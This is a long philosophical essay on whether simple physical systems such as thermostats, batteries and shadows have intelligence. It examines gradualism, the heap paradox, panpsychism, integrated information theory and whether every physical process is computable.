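# Whether thermostats and simple physical processes are intelligent

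## The question, the terms and the examples

Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about how simple a thing can be and still be intelligent. One view is that intelligence comes in degrees and never falls to zero, so a thermostat has a little of it and a discharging battery has less. The opposing view is that a person who recognises a flower is doing something different in kind from anything a battery does. The dispute is much older than computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, the Greek philosopher Thales noticed that magnets can move themselves and concluded that they have minds.

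Four ordinary events make the disagreement concrete.

A person walks past a garden and recognises a rose. Light from the petals reaches the retina, where receptor cells turn it into electrical signals. These travel along the optic nerve to the brain, where nerve cells respond in a pattern that depends on what the person has seen before. The person can then name the flower or bend down to smell it. People sometimes mistake a plastic rose for a real one and respond in the same way.

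A thermostat holds a room at 20 °C. In an old-fashioned model, a strip made of two metals bends as the air cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other. A little below 20 °C, the strip touches a contact and the heater comes on. As the room warms, the strip straightens and moves away from the contact, and the heater stops.

When a battery lights a bulb, a chemical reaction at one terminal frees electrons, which flow through the wire and the filament to a second reaction at the other terminal. The current heats the filament until it glows. As the chemicals run out, the current falls and the bulb dims, and nothing in the circuit measures the dimming or responds to it.

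A fence post casts a shadow on a lawn, and the shadow moves during the day as the Earth turns. The sun and the post produce the shadow at each moment, and the shadow at noon plays no part in producing the shadow at one o'clock.

### Intelligence, consciousness, goals and computation

Much of the argument about these cases goes wrong because people confuse four different properties. Intelligence is the disputed one, and its definitions need a longer discussion. The other three are easier to define.

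In the sense most common in philosophy today, something is conscious if there is something it is like to be it, meaning it has experience, however basic. Panpsychism is the view that mind, usually meaning experience, exists in all matter. Most panpsychists today claim that electrons and quarks have experience, but do not claim that these particles think. They also need not hold that a rock has a mind, only that its smallest parts have mental properties. A panpsychist could therefore believe that the electrons in the battery have experience and still think that the battery has no intelligence.

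A system is goal-directed, in a minimal sense, if its behaviour tends towards some end state and compensates for disturbances along the way. The thermostat is the standard example, since it runs the heater for longer when a window is open. Calling the thermostat an agent is a stronger claim, and saying that it thinks is stronger still. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which sets out a theory of what makes something an agent, treats the thermostat's setpoint as a "minimal mandate" but denies that the thermostat is an agent, because it only compares one temperature with another and never weighs what the situation calls for. In *Does a Thermostat Think?*, Callahan (2012) argued that a thermostat's ability to regulate a house no more shows that it thinks than a forklift's strength shows that it knows how to lift. He rejected only the inference from regulation to thought, and left open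 that the thermostat might think, for instance if panpsychism is true.

Computation, in the everyday sense, means following definite rules step by step to get from an input to an output. A pocket calculator does this when it multiplies two numbers, and hardly anyone calls it intelligent. Even people who think intelligence is computation tend to agree. In *Intelligence as Computation*, the roboticist Brock (2024) takes a fully computational view of the mind but holds that only some computations are intelligent, and that researchers have yet to find the principles that distinguish them. This matters for projects like the one described in the Santa Fe Institute's *Seeking intelligence no biology*, in which the physicists Jim Crutchfield and Alfred Hübler set out to measure intelligence in physical systems under the rule that "no biology is allowed". The project is motivated partly by the idea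 that even tiny chemical reactions perform computations. If Brock is right, showing that the reactions in a battery compute would not show that they are intelligent. They may not compute at all, since *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) notes that there is no consensus on how to tell whether a given physical system is acting as a computer.

### Working definitions of intelligence

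Intelligence has no standard definition. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and thought most overlapped. The common features they found were that intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, that it relates to success at some goal, and that it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and surroundings. They summarized these as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

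The person in the garden easily meets the definition because of everything else that person can do. The definition fits a system with abilities better than it fits a single act of recognition. The thermostat is a marginal case. It has something like a goal and works in both summer and winter, but it has only one goal and one way of pursuing it. The battery and the shadow don't seem to meet the definition, unless a battery going flat counts as achieving a goal.

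A second family of definitions is about solving problems. In the same collection, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defines intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", which excludes the thermostat if holding a room at 20 °C is easy. The psychologist W. V. Bingham restricts intelligence to organisms solving new problems, which excludes the thermostat by stipulation. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) makes the idea quantitative by defining intelligence as search efficiency, roughly how much less effort a system needs to reach a goal than blind trial would need. It divides the effort of a random walk to the goal by the effort the organism actually uses, then takes the base-10 logarithm, so a hundredfold saving scores 2. Chis-Ciure and Levin built the measure for living things, but a thermostat could probably get a score too, since a heater that switched on and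 off at random would hold 20 °C poorly. To score the battery or the shadow, someone would first have to say what its goal is.

The third sort of definition concerns control. *Intelligence is adaptive control of energy through information*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, measures intelligence by how well a system uses information and feedback to steer energy into useful work as conditions change. Its author says that a rock has "essentially zero" intelligence, a battery "stores energy but does not decide", and a thermostat senses and acts "on one tiny axis", scoring perhaps a thousandth of a unit. The shadow neither senses nor steers, so it would presumably score essentially zero too. The author adds that this is not a definition of consciousness.

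At first sight, the person is intelligent under all three approaches, the thermostat is a borderline case, and the battery and the shadow are not intelligent. Someone who wants to call the battery intelligent has to show that this first impression is wrong, or propose a looser definition and justify it by something other than the wish to include batteries.

Tightening the definition is also difficult. Requiring learning would exclude a thermostat, whose strip bends the same way after twenty years of use. But the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues on the site Wolfram Science that learning and memory occur in any system where inputs leave lasting structures that affect later behaviour. His example is a fluid that carves a long-term pattern into a solid surface. Djordjevic (2026) addresses cases like this in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*. Crystals, hurricanes and flames build or maintain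 order, and some such systems even retain information about their surroundings, but on his account internal structure counts towards intelligence only if it helps the system to predict, to act and to keep itself going. A groove in a rock does not help the water do any of these things. This reply seems right, though it relies on a notion of usefulness that a gradualist may also want to treat as a matter of degree.

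### Degree and kind

Temperature is a matter of degree. A cup of tea at 60 °C and a lake at 10 °C have the same property in different amounts, and every ordinary object is above absolute zero. Baldness comes in degrees too, and nobody can identify the exact hair whose loss makes a man bald, but a man with a full head of hair is not even slightly bald.

Being a prime number, by contrast, is all or nothing. Seven is prime and eight is not, and eleven is no more prime than three. This is true even though the whole numbers increase in small, equal steps.

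Gradualism is the view that intelligence comes in degrees and has no sharp lower boundary. Strong gradualism adds that every physical process has some intelligence, however little. If intelligence is like baldness, gradualism is true but strong gradualism is false, because there is no exact point at which intelligence begins, yet a shadow still has none. Strong gradualism requires intelligence to be like temperature, which every ordinary object has, and the lack of a sharp boundary is not enough to show that.

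Two things can differ in kind while one of them still comes in degrees. Piano performances range from dreadful to superb, but a landslide is not a piano performance at all. So someone who thinks that recognising a rose differs in kind from discharging can agree that a botanist is better at recognising roses than a toddler. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, allowed for both kinds of difference in the definition that Legg and Hutter collected, in which "kinds and degrees" of intelligence occur in people, many animals and some machines.

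Gradualism also does not require the assumption that all intelligent beings fit, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls the "linear model". A gradualist can instead say that intelligence varies along several dimensions, such as breadth, flexibility and memory, with no sharp cutoff on any of them.

### Turing machines and computability

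One argument for strong gradualism starts from the claim that brains and batteries are both computable. The exact meaning of "computable" comes from work the English mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936.

A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table of rules determines what it prints, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example that starts on a blank tape and prints 010101 and so on forever. In the first state the machine prints 0, moves right and enters the second state; in the second it prints 1, moves right and returns to the first.

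Adding 3 and 4 is slightly more complicated. Suppose a row of *n* + 1 ones stands for the number *n*, so the tape starts with four ones, a zero, and five ones. The machine erases the leftmost one, then changes the zero between the rows into a one, which leaves an unbroken row of nine. It erases one more from the left and stops. The remaining eight ones stand for 7, and the machine does not need to understand what a number is at any step.

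Something is computable if a Turing machine, following a step-by-step procedure, could work it out to any desired precision. One third, π and *e* are all computable, although their digits never end. Most real numbers are not computable, because there are far more real numbers than Turing machine programs. The programs can be listed as first, second, third and so on, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are too many real numbers to list this way. The definition allows unlimited tape and time, so it counts some functions as computable even though they would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

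The Church–Turing thesis connects this imaginary device with an older, informal idea. Mathematicians call a method "effective" if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, produces its result in a finite number of steps, and can be carried out by a person with only paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute any mathematical function whose values can be found by an effective method. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached the thesis independently, from definitions that looked quite different but picked out the same functions.

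The Church-Turing thesis is about what a clerk can do by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that a "computer" in 1936 was a person employed to calculate, and that some of the claims that now go by the thesis's name are "at best very distant relatives" of the original. The computability premise, that every physical process is computable, including those in brains, goes well beyond the mathematical thesis and needs its own defence.

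Being computable is also different from computing. An astronomer can calculate where the fence post's shadow will fall at a given time, but it doesn't follow that the shadow computes anything. Pancomputationalists, however, hold that every physical process computes something.

### Who holds what

Strong gradualists put all four examples on one continuum with no zero. Wolfram leans that way when he argues that the usual marks of intelligence appear in systems nobody would normally call intelligent. The biologist Michael Levin is harder to place. In an interview with Thought Economics, he called a continuum the null hypothesis, said that it reaches far below gene networks, and suggested that intelligence may be built into the physical world. But he also said that at the lowest level of mechanism, below anything that can hold a quantity steady, "nothing knows anything". The thermostat is above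 that level, while the battery and the shadow seem to be at it.

Other gradualists do not extend intelligence as far. Some extend it only to systems with feedback control, which measure a quantity, compare it with a target and act to reduce the difference. The LessWrong essay is close to this position, since it gives the thermostat a tiny score and the rock next to nothing. Others extend it only to living things. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that all living systems are cognitive because they maintain themselves, which a thermostat does not do.

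A third camp thinks the answer depends on who is describing the system. In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam regard intelligence as a label that people apply to a set of separate traits, usually when something does better than they expected. On that account, a thermostat might seem clever to someone until they opened the case and saw the strip. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires, also gives the describer a role. Levin's method does too, but it adds a check. *Against Mind Blindness* describes a claim about a system's mind as a bet that certain tools will work on it, such as rewiring, rewards and punishments, or friendship, and everyone can see whether they work.

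Finally, some see a difference of kind. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) acknowledges that some approaches in AI count thermostats as agents, but it reserves the word for systems that deliberate using a model of the world and regards the wider usage as metaphorical. The usual argument about the rose concerns error. A person who bends down to smell a plastic rose has mistaken it for a real one, whereas a battery can leak or fail without being mistaken about anything. The thermostat is a difficult case for this view too. If a candle is placed under its metal strip, the heater stays off in a freezing room, and it is not obvious whether the thermostat has made a mistake or the metal has only bent.

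## The argument that no line can be drawn between mind and matter

One argument for strong gradualism starts from the fact that intelligent people develop, by small steps, from things that do not seem intelligent at all:

1. Adult humans are intelligent.
2. A series of small steps connects each adult to a fertilised egg, and a longer series connects the human species to single-celled ancestors and then to lifeless chemistry.
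3. No small step turns a thing without a mind into a thing with one.
4. So there is some mind at the far end of each series.

Levin relies on the shorter series. Every adult was once a single cell, and a chemist could describe that cell without mentioning beliefs or goals. The cell divided many times, its descendants formed tissues, and one of those tissues became a brain. Embryologists have found no moment in this process at which a mind suddenly appears. Levin therefore thinks that an adult's intelligence is an enlarged version of abilities the first cell already had, and that anyone who draws a sharp line must explain what changed at that point. He also supports his view with experimental evidence about what cells can do.

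An argument that starts from a fertilised egg does not extend to batteries, because the egg is already a living cell. The English mathematician W. K. Clifford extended the argument to lifeless matter in the 1870s. In his lecture *Body and Mind*, he distinguished nerve messages that go straight from the senses to the muscles from those that take a detour, which he called the "loop-line" and linked to consciousness. A cat has less of it than a person, and simpler animals have less still. Clifford could not believe that an entirely new kind of fact had appeared somewhere in the line of descent, and he pointed out that nobody could say where. He concluded that even an amoeba has something of the same nature as human consciousness, only inconceivably simpler. Since living matter arose from lifeless matter by continuous physical processes, he extended the conclusion to every motion of matter, "in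 order to save continuity in our belief".

His own measure of consciousness does not support this conclusion, because an amoeba has no nerves and so no loop-line. He reached it because he thought consciousness was too different from matter to have started at any point.

Clifford, in *Pamprotopsiquismo* (a Portuguese translation of part of an essay from 1878), called the basic ingredient mind-stuff. He held that a moving molecule has a small piece of mind-stuff but no mind or consciousness. On the underside of a jellyfish the pieces combine into the first faint sentience, and in a human brain into a consciousness with intelligence and will. Clifford therefore had to say that a feeling can exist without belonging to anyone's consciousness. Just before turning to Clifford's essay, a reviewer in The Spectator in January 1878 discussed a similar suggestion about reflexes and asked whose feeling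 it could be if nobody was aware of it.

Clifford, one of the best-known defenders of the continuity argument, did not think that it made molecules intelligent. He said explicitly that the elements of a mind are not themselves rational, intelligent or conscious. In the lecture he even concluded that, as far as anyone can tell, animals are the only things whose intelligence has played a part in events in the Solar System.

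The American psychologist and philosopher William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), stated the argument more clearly than Clifford had, and then attacked it. The atoms that once drifted in a nebula now make up human brains, and evolution has only rearranged them. Consciousness, however, looks like something new. Some evolutionists tried to make the break seem smaller by calling the earliest consciousness "nascent", meaning not quite born. James compared them to a girl in a novel who excuses her illegitimate baby by saying it was very small. If consciousness is a new kind of thing, a tiny amount of it breaks the continuity as badly as a large amount. An evolutionist who wants no break has to suppose that every atom had a speck of consciousness from the beginning. James called these specks mind-dust.

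### The paradox of the heap

A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. It seems to follow that a single grain is a heap, and even that an empty floor is one. Ancient writers credited this paradox to Eubulides of Miletus, who lived in the fourth century BC.

The continuity argument has the same form, with generations or days since conception in place of grains. Philosophers disagree about where the heap argument goes wrong, but hardly any of them accept its conclusion. Some think there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, and that nobody can know what it is. Others think the word "heap" is too vague to fix a number, but that every reasonable way of making it precise would draw a line somewhere, so it is false that a grain never makes a difference. Still others think that truth comes in degrees, and that each removal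 makes "this is a heap" slightly less true until, after a million removals, it is plainly false. All of them can agree that an empty floor is not a heap. Premise 3 can be challenged in the same ways, so the failure to find the step at which mind began is not evidence that mind was there all along.

Dennett liked an example from biology. Mammals descend from reptile-like animals, and no birth along the way was the birth of the first mammal. This seems to imply that mammals go back forever, since every mammal must then have had a mammal for a mother, but their much earlier bacterial ancestors were not mammals to any degree.

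The same reasoning applies to series of small changes where its conclusion is clearly false. In principle, an engineer could turn a battery into a teapot by moving one atom at a time, and no single move would turn something that is not remotely a teapot into a teapot, yet a battery is not even slightly a teapot.

Without premise 3, the small steps are compatible with three possibilities. Intelligence might have a blurred lower boundary, as baldness does, with things below it that have no intelligence at all. It might be a quantity that falls to exactly zero, like the petrol in a tank. Or it might keep shrinking without ever reaching zero, which is the only case in which strong gradualism could be true.

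Even if intelligence declines in small steps, that does not show whether it ever reaches zero. Suppose an adult has 100 units of intelligence. If each step back removes one unit, the series runs 100, 99, 98 and reaches zero at the hundredth step. If each step removes one per cent of what is left, the series runs 100, 99, 98.01, and about 0.004 of a unit remains after a thousand steps. Near the human end, nobody could tell the two series apart. A strong gradualist therefore needs a reason beyond the smallness of the steps to think that intelligence declines by percentages.

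The small steps do support ordinary gradualism. An embryo at five months is a plausible borderline case, and perhaps a worm is too. But the series does not include the battery or the shadow, because nobody descends from them.

Shifting the burden of proof can strengthen the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may be more reasonable to extend any theory of mind to everything until someone shows otherwise. Whether it is seems to depend on the theory. If having a mind means having experience, and nobody knows what experience requires, it makes sense to be cautious about saying where it stops. But if intelligence means being able to reach goals in varied surroundings, the definition already gives a reason to exclude a shadow, which a gradualist has to answer.

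Dennett described the cases in between by saying that simple systems "sorta" believe, want or understand things. A chess program sorta wants to protect its queen, and a thermostat sorta believes that the room is cold. The word is useful because it lets a biologist describe a half-developed ability without deciding whether it is the real thing. But it covers two different situations. A child with fifty words of French sorta speaks French and has a small amount of the real ability, while a parrot that says "bonjour" also sorta speaks French but arguably has none of it. So someone can agree that a thermostat sorta believes without agreeing that it has a little of what people have. "Sorta" is also harder to apply to the battery, because it is unclear what the battery would sorta believe.

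### Sudden changes from gradual causes

Premise 3 also assumes that small causes have only small effects, which is often false. If someone cools a glass of water steadily, its temperature falls to 0 °C and stays there while the water turns to ice. Very pure, still water can remain liquid several degrees below that, and then a tap on the glass makes ice spread through it in seconds. Similarly, a thermostat's strip bends smoothly as the room cools, but the heater switches on in an instant.

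James gave his own examples. As someone blows harder through a tube, the note gets louder until it suddenly jumps up an octave. A gas flame grows as more gas reaches it, then suddenly shoots up into a ragged, hissing streamer.

James used the same idea against an argument by the German philosopher Leibniz, who thought that a person on the beach who hears the roar of the sea must hear each separate wave a little, because "of 100,000 zeros one can never make a quantity". James replied that although a pound weight tips a balance, one ounce does not move it at all. The ounce only helps to move it once the other fifteen ounces are there. In the same way, a very faint stimulus may affect a nerve without producing even a faint perception.

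Sudden change may happen in minds too. In *Consciousness*, the neuroscientists Tononi and Koch (2014) imagined gradually weakening the 200 million nerve fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. Their theory of consciousness predicts that at some point a minimal further change would split one mind into two, though nobody has run the experiment.

A gradualist can answer that these changes are gradual when examined closely. Ice spreads from a tiny crystal, one layer of molecules at a time, and the thermostat's contact takes a few thousandths of a second to close. That is fair, but it does not restore premise 3, because water at 20 °C is not slightly frozen. A gradual process can produce something that was not present in small amounts from the start. This does not show that intelligence appeared suddenly, either in evolution or in childhood.

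### Why experience might be different

James's joke about the baby suggests a better argument, which does not depend on the size of the steps. A heap is only an arrangement of grains, so it is no mystery that enough grains make a heap. If experience is not an arrangement of anything else, the analogy with heaps fails.

In *Realistic Monism* (2006), the philosopher Galen Strawson defends this line of thought. He starts from physicalism, the view that everything real is physical, and adds that experience is certainly real. So when physical stuff forms a brain, it constitutes experience by itself. Most physicalists also believe that the ultimate pieces of matter have no experience, so they have to say that experience emerges from matter that wholly lacks it.

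Strawson agrees that some properties emerge. A single water molecule is not liquid, but a large number of them are, because they slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice. He says it is as easy to get a liquid from molecules that are not liquid as to get "a cricket team from eleven things that are not cricket teams". In these cases, someone who knew everything about the parts could see why the whole is as it is. He thinks no description of the shape, mass, charge and motion of particles without experience could explain in this way why together they produce the feeling of seeing red. He compares getting experience from such particles to making something with a size out of points that have no size, which he regards as absurd. If emergence must always have a reason in the nature of the parts, the parts of a brain must already involve experience.

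This argument attributes experience only to the parts of brains. Coleman extends it to all matter in *Mind under matter*. People constantly exchange atoms with their surroundings, and any suitable atom could become part of a brain. So if the atoms in a brain must have experience, atoms everywhere must have it, including those in a battery.

The usual objection is that the parts might have some unknown property that is not experience but makes experience intelligible once the parts combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view panprotopsychism and says Strawson has not clearly ruled it out. A more basic objection is that failing to see how something could happen is weak evidence that it could not. Strawson would reply that "intelligible" describes the facts, not anyone's state of knowledge, but he still has to rely on human judgement about which facts could be intelligible.

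### The combination problem

James raised a difficulty for panpsychism. Even if every atom in a brain has some slight experience, it is not clear how billions of these experiences could combine into one person's experience of looking at a rose.

James asked his readers to imagine twelve men, each thinking of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand together, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. Similarly, a hundred feelings packed together as tightly as possible each remain the feeling they were. If a consciousness of the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could have deduced it from the other hundred. A panpsychist who accepts this has to admit that something new appears, which mind-dust was supposed to prevent.

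He also objected on physical grounds. If specks of mind themselves combined, cutting a nerve tract should not matter, because the specks on either side of the cut could still float free and fuse. But damage that separates the hearing area of a person's brain from the rest also separates the words they hear from their other ideas.

Philosophers now call this the combination problem, and panpsychists have several replies. Some say that a person's experience consists in the experiences of particles, much as a party consists in people dancing and drinking. Others say that the small minds cause a new and larger one. William Seager and Hedda Hassel Mørch each defend a version in which the small minds fuse into the large one and stop existing separately. David Papineau objected to such theories that a fundamentally new mind should make some detectable difference to how cells behave, and biologists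 have found no sign of one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Philip Goff also complains that panpsychists may be no better able than anyone else to explain how human consciousness arises from its parts, which would undo the advantage Strawson claimed for them.

James himself later came round to a form of panpsychism, in spite of his objections.

### Experience without intelligence

Even if panpsychists can solve the combination problem, most of them are not strong gradualists, because they attribute only experience to matter. The view that thought is everywhere, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls pancognitivism, has few defenders today. Analytic philosophers have traditionally taken a thought to be an attitude to some definite claim, such as believing that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. Many philosophers doubt that even animals have such attitudes, whereas an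 extremely simple kind of experience can at least be coherently attributed to an electron. One exception, mentioned in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Panpsychism*, is Carlos Montemayor, who argued in 2019 for a version of panpsychism in which attention and rationality are fundamental and found everywhere.

Strawson's argument applies only to experience because it relies on experience seeming impossible to build out of other things. Nobody has a comparable argument about the ability to find food or do sums.

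The distinction between experience and ability is especially clear in Tononi's integrated information theory, which identifies the amount of consciousness in a system with a quantity called Φ (phi). To calculate Φ, one works out how the system's present state constrains its own past and future states, then cuts the system at its weakest link and measures how much of that structure the cut destroys. If the cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and the system is just a collection of separate parts.

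Barthelmeß, Furbach and Schon (2020), in *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning*, recount a thought experiment that Tononi used to introduce integrated information theory. A person watches a screen and says "light" or "dark" as it goes on and off. A photodiode, a simple electronic light sensor, can do the same job by beeping. The person's brain, however, enters one of an enormous number of possible states, and its parts affect one another. A camera with a million sensors also has an enormous number of states, but its sensors are not connected, so it does not integrate the information.

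Tononi and Koch hold that a photodiode has a very small amount of experience when it is connected to a memory that stores a single bit. In their view, it experiences only the difference between "this" and "not this", because experiencing light or dark would take many more concepts. They compare its consciousness to the heat in matter one degree above absolute zero, which is tiny but real.

Tononi and Koch reject strong gradualism about consciousness, although the comparison with temperature seems to suggest it. They say that consciousness comes in degrees but is not present everywhere. A grain of sand, treated for the sake of argument as having no distinguishable states, has a Φ of zero, and so does a sand dune, because adding zeros gives zero. They also answer James by saying that a system is conscious only if its Φ is higher than that of any system it overlaps with, so two people in conversation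 are two minds and do not form a third. In one of their examples, five small groups of elements each have a Φ of 0.19 while the larger system they form has only 0.03, so only the small groups count as conscious. Whether or not the theory is true, it gives a worked-out example of a property that comes in degrees and is present in very simple devices, yet is completely absent from some things.

The theory also separates consciousness from ability. In a feed-forward network, signals only pass forward from one layer of units to the next. Such networks can find faces in photographs and read postcodes, but on this theory they have no consciousness. A photodiode with one bit of memory, which can do almost nothing, would therefore have more experience than a feed-forward network that recognised roses. If the theory is right, we can infer very little about how intelligent something is from how conscious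 it is.

### Panpsychists who do include intelligence

A few writers link mind as ability more closely to mind as experience. Barthelmeß and colleagues describe the "gradual panpsychism" of Patrick Spät, who takes the simplest form of mind to be the ability to process information. He borrows his idea of information from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who defined a bit of information as a difference that makes a difference. Spät adds that a system containing several differences has to select among them, and he treats this selection as a decision. He also follows the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in rejecting arbitrary breaks in nature, so he attributes rudimentary mental properties to cells, bacteria and even electrons. In his view, mind becomes more specific as matter becomes more complex.

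This is close to strong gradualism, but it depends mostly on Bateson's definition. A difference in temperature makes a difference to the thermostat's strip, the loss of chemicals in the battery makes a difference to the bulb, and a passing cloud makes a difference to the shadow. If that is enough for information processing, nearly every cause and effect qualifies. Requiring selection might exclude some of these cases, since nothing in the battery appears to choose between alternatives. But if selection only means that one thing happens and not another, the shadow meets that requirement too.

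The philosopher John Searle objected that consciousness cannot spread over the universe "like a thin veneer of jam", because there must be a point where one person's consciousness stops and another's starts. Intelligence raises a similar problem. If the discharging battery is slightly intelligent, it is unclear whether the intelligence belongs to the battery, to the battery with its wire and bulb, or to the whole room that the bulb lights and warms. Tononi and Koch have a rule for drawing such boundaries around a conscious system, and a strong gradualist about intelligence would need one too.

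Brian Tomasik (2014) argues in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* that every physical process has some kind of consciousness, however alien. He identifies consciousness with what a system computes, and he counts any lawlike change from input conditions to output conditions as a computation, whether or not a Turing machine could reproduce it. Every physical process is a computation by this definition, though a stricter one might exclude some processes, such as those in a battery.

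His subject is consciousness, but he describes it using abilities that also belong to intelligence, such as recognising stimuli, combining information and selecting actions. He also thinks that minds capable of more complex thought generally have richer inner lives, though he allows exceptions. Mr Spock, calmly working out the best course of action, may succeed better than a baby crying for its bottle but feel no more than the baby does. His main reason for thinking that everything is conscious is that neuroscience shows no break between the brain processes people call conscious and the rest. Some information spreads widely through the brain, where memory and speech can use it, and some stays local, but the difference is fuzzy. As with the heap, this fuzziness is a good reason to doubt that there is a sharp line, but a poor reason to conclude that everything is conscious.

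Tomasik's second argument applies to concepts in general. He treats a concept as a cluster of similar things, with typical examples near the centre. Everything is some finite distance from the centre of the cluster for "conscious", so nothing has a similarity of exactly zero. The same could be said of "intelligent". But a thing can be a finite distance from the centre without having any of the property. Lisbon is closer to Paris than Tokyo is, for example, but no part of either city is in Paris. Tomasik accepts that his argument applies to nearly every concept, which implies that a battery is also very slightly a teapot. He regards talk about consciousness as partly a kind of poetry, and his concern is largely ethical, so he finds it more useful to ask how much weight to give each process. He would give an insect vastly more than a plant. That may be a sensible way to decide what to care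 about, but giving a battery some weight does not change what it can do.

### Whether abilities combine

The combination problem looks much less serious for intelligence than for experience, as electronic logic gates show. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only when both are. Neither gate can add by itself, but if an engineer sends the same two binary digits to both, the XOR gate gives the units digit of their sum and the AND gate gives the digit to carry. For 1 and 1, the carry is 1 and the units digit is 0, which makes 10, or two in binary. With a few more gates in each column to handle the digit carried from the column before, the circuit can add long numbers.

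Anyone who follows the wiring can see why the circuit adds. No further fact is left to explain, and nobody needs to suppose that each gate could already add a little. Like Strawson's cricket team, the circuit has a property that none of its parts has. Parts can produce such a property if someone connects them in the right way, rather than just piling them up.

This fits James's own view that things combine only through their joint effect on something else, as muscle fibres do by pulling on one tendon. An ability is usually an ability to affect something else, so abilities can combine in this way. If James's twelve men shouted their words in the right order, they could warn a stranger about a fire, even though none of them was conscious of the whole warning.

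Dennett similarly explained intelligence by imagining an intelligent agent divided into a team of less clever agents, and each of those into a team of simpler ones. The division continues until the members of the lowest team only have to remember whether to answer yes or no, which a switch can do. The explanation succeeds only if these members have no intelligence, because any they had would still need to be explained.

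The best argument for panpsychism does not work for intelligence. Thomas Nagel's 1979 version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia presents it, has four premises: living things consist entirely of ordinary matter, their mental states are real, every property of a complex thing follows intelligibly from the properties of its parts, and mental states do not follow intelligibly from physical properties alone. The last premise is at least plausible for experience, but it is false for the ability to add or to keep a room at 20 °C.

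Recognising a rose is harder to explain than adding, and nobody can yet trace the whole process in a person's brain. But feed-forward networks recognise faces and cats using units that do little more than add up signals and pass on the result, so recognition, in the sense of sorting things correctly, can also come from parts that lack it. Some philosophers will say that real intelligence also requires understanding. If they think understanding involves experience, Strawson's argument becomes relevant again, but so does the problem of the twelve men.

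A strong gradualist could reply that a gate's ability to respond differently to different inputs is already a small amount of intelligence. But everything physical has abilities in that sense. The battery can drive a current, and the post can block the sun. If every such ability counts as a little intelligence, strong gradualism is true, but only because "intelligence" then means having effects.

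## The premise that every physical process is computable

Another argument for strong gradualism relies on computation instead of ancestry. It has three steps:

1. Every physical process is computable, including what happens in a brain.
2. Anything computable is itself computing.
3. Intelligence consists in computing, so every physical process has some intelligence.

This argument implies that the fence post's shadow is slightly intelligent, because its path is computable. The step from being computable to computing depends on what makes something a computer, but the first and last steps are open to doubt regardless.

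### From clerks to physical systems

Turing supported the original Church–Turing thesis by listing the limits of a human clerk, who can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and can change only one at a time. Machines, rivers and brains need not have these limits.

Robin Gandy, Turing's student, extended the analysis to machines whose parts all change at once. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak describe his thesis as the claim that every discrete, deterministic physical assembly is computable. A discrete assembly has separate parts that change in separate steps, and in a deterministic one each state fixes the next. Gandy also assumed that signals have a maximum speed and that parts have a minimum size. Only a limited number of neighbours can then affect a part in one step, so a Turing machine can work out the next state by going through the parts one by one.

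In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine, which can run any program, could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Wolfram independently published a similar thesis that year. In *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) give a version that is essentially the computability premise, in which a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any chosen accuracy.

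Philosophers call claims of this sort the physical Church–Turing thesis. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, distinguished a modest version, which covers only physical systems that compute, from bold versions, which cover every physical process. He defended the modest version, which does not help a strong gradualist because it applies to the shadow only if the shadow already counts as a computer.

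Copeland and Shagrir add a "super-bold" version, according to which a Turing machine could also answer every physical question about a system, including questions about its endless future. The argument for strong gradualism does not depend on this version. Anyone can simulate a Turing machine step by step, but Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every machine and every starting tape, whether the machine will ever stop. In 2015, Toby Cubitt and two colleagues proved a similar limit in physics. No algorithm can always tell, from a description of how neighbouring atoms interact in a sheet of unlimited size, whether there is a gap between the material's lowest energy and the next. A computer might still be able to simulate what any such sheet does.

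### Continuous quantities, waves and chance

The main evidence for the premise is that physicists routinely calculate what physical systems will do, and nobody has found a system whose behavior is known to be impossible to calculate in principle, apart from the effects of chance. Copeland and Shagrir write that there is "not a shred of evidence" against even the super-bold version in the actual universe, though they think it far too early to call it true. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, add that proofs like Cubitt's always rely on some kind of infinity, so they establish limits on physicists' models and not on nature. Physicists' success at calculation is probably weaker evidence than it looks, since they tend to prefer theories they can calculate with.

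The shadow is a good test case because its formula is simple. Its length is the height of the post divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A post one metre tall casts a shadow of 1 metre when the sun is at 45 degrees and about 1.73 metres at 30 degrees. But if space is continuous, the exact height of a real post is almost certainly a number whose digits no Turing machine can print. Deutsch pointed out that a Turing machine therefore cannot perfectly simulate the continuous systems of classical physics.

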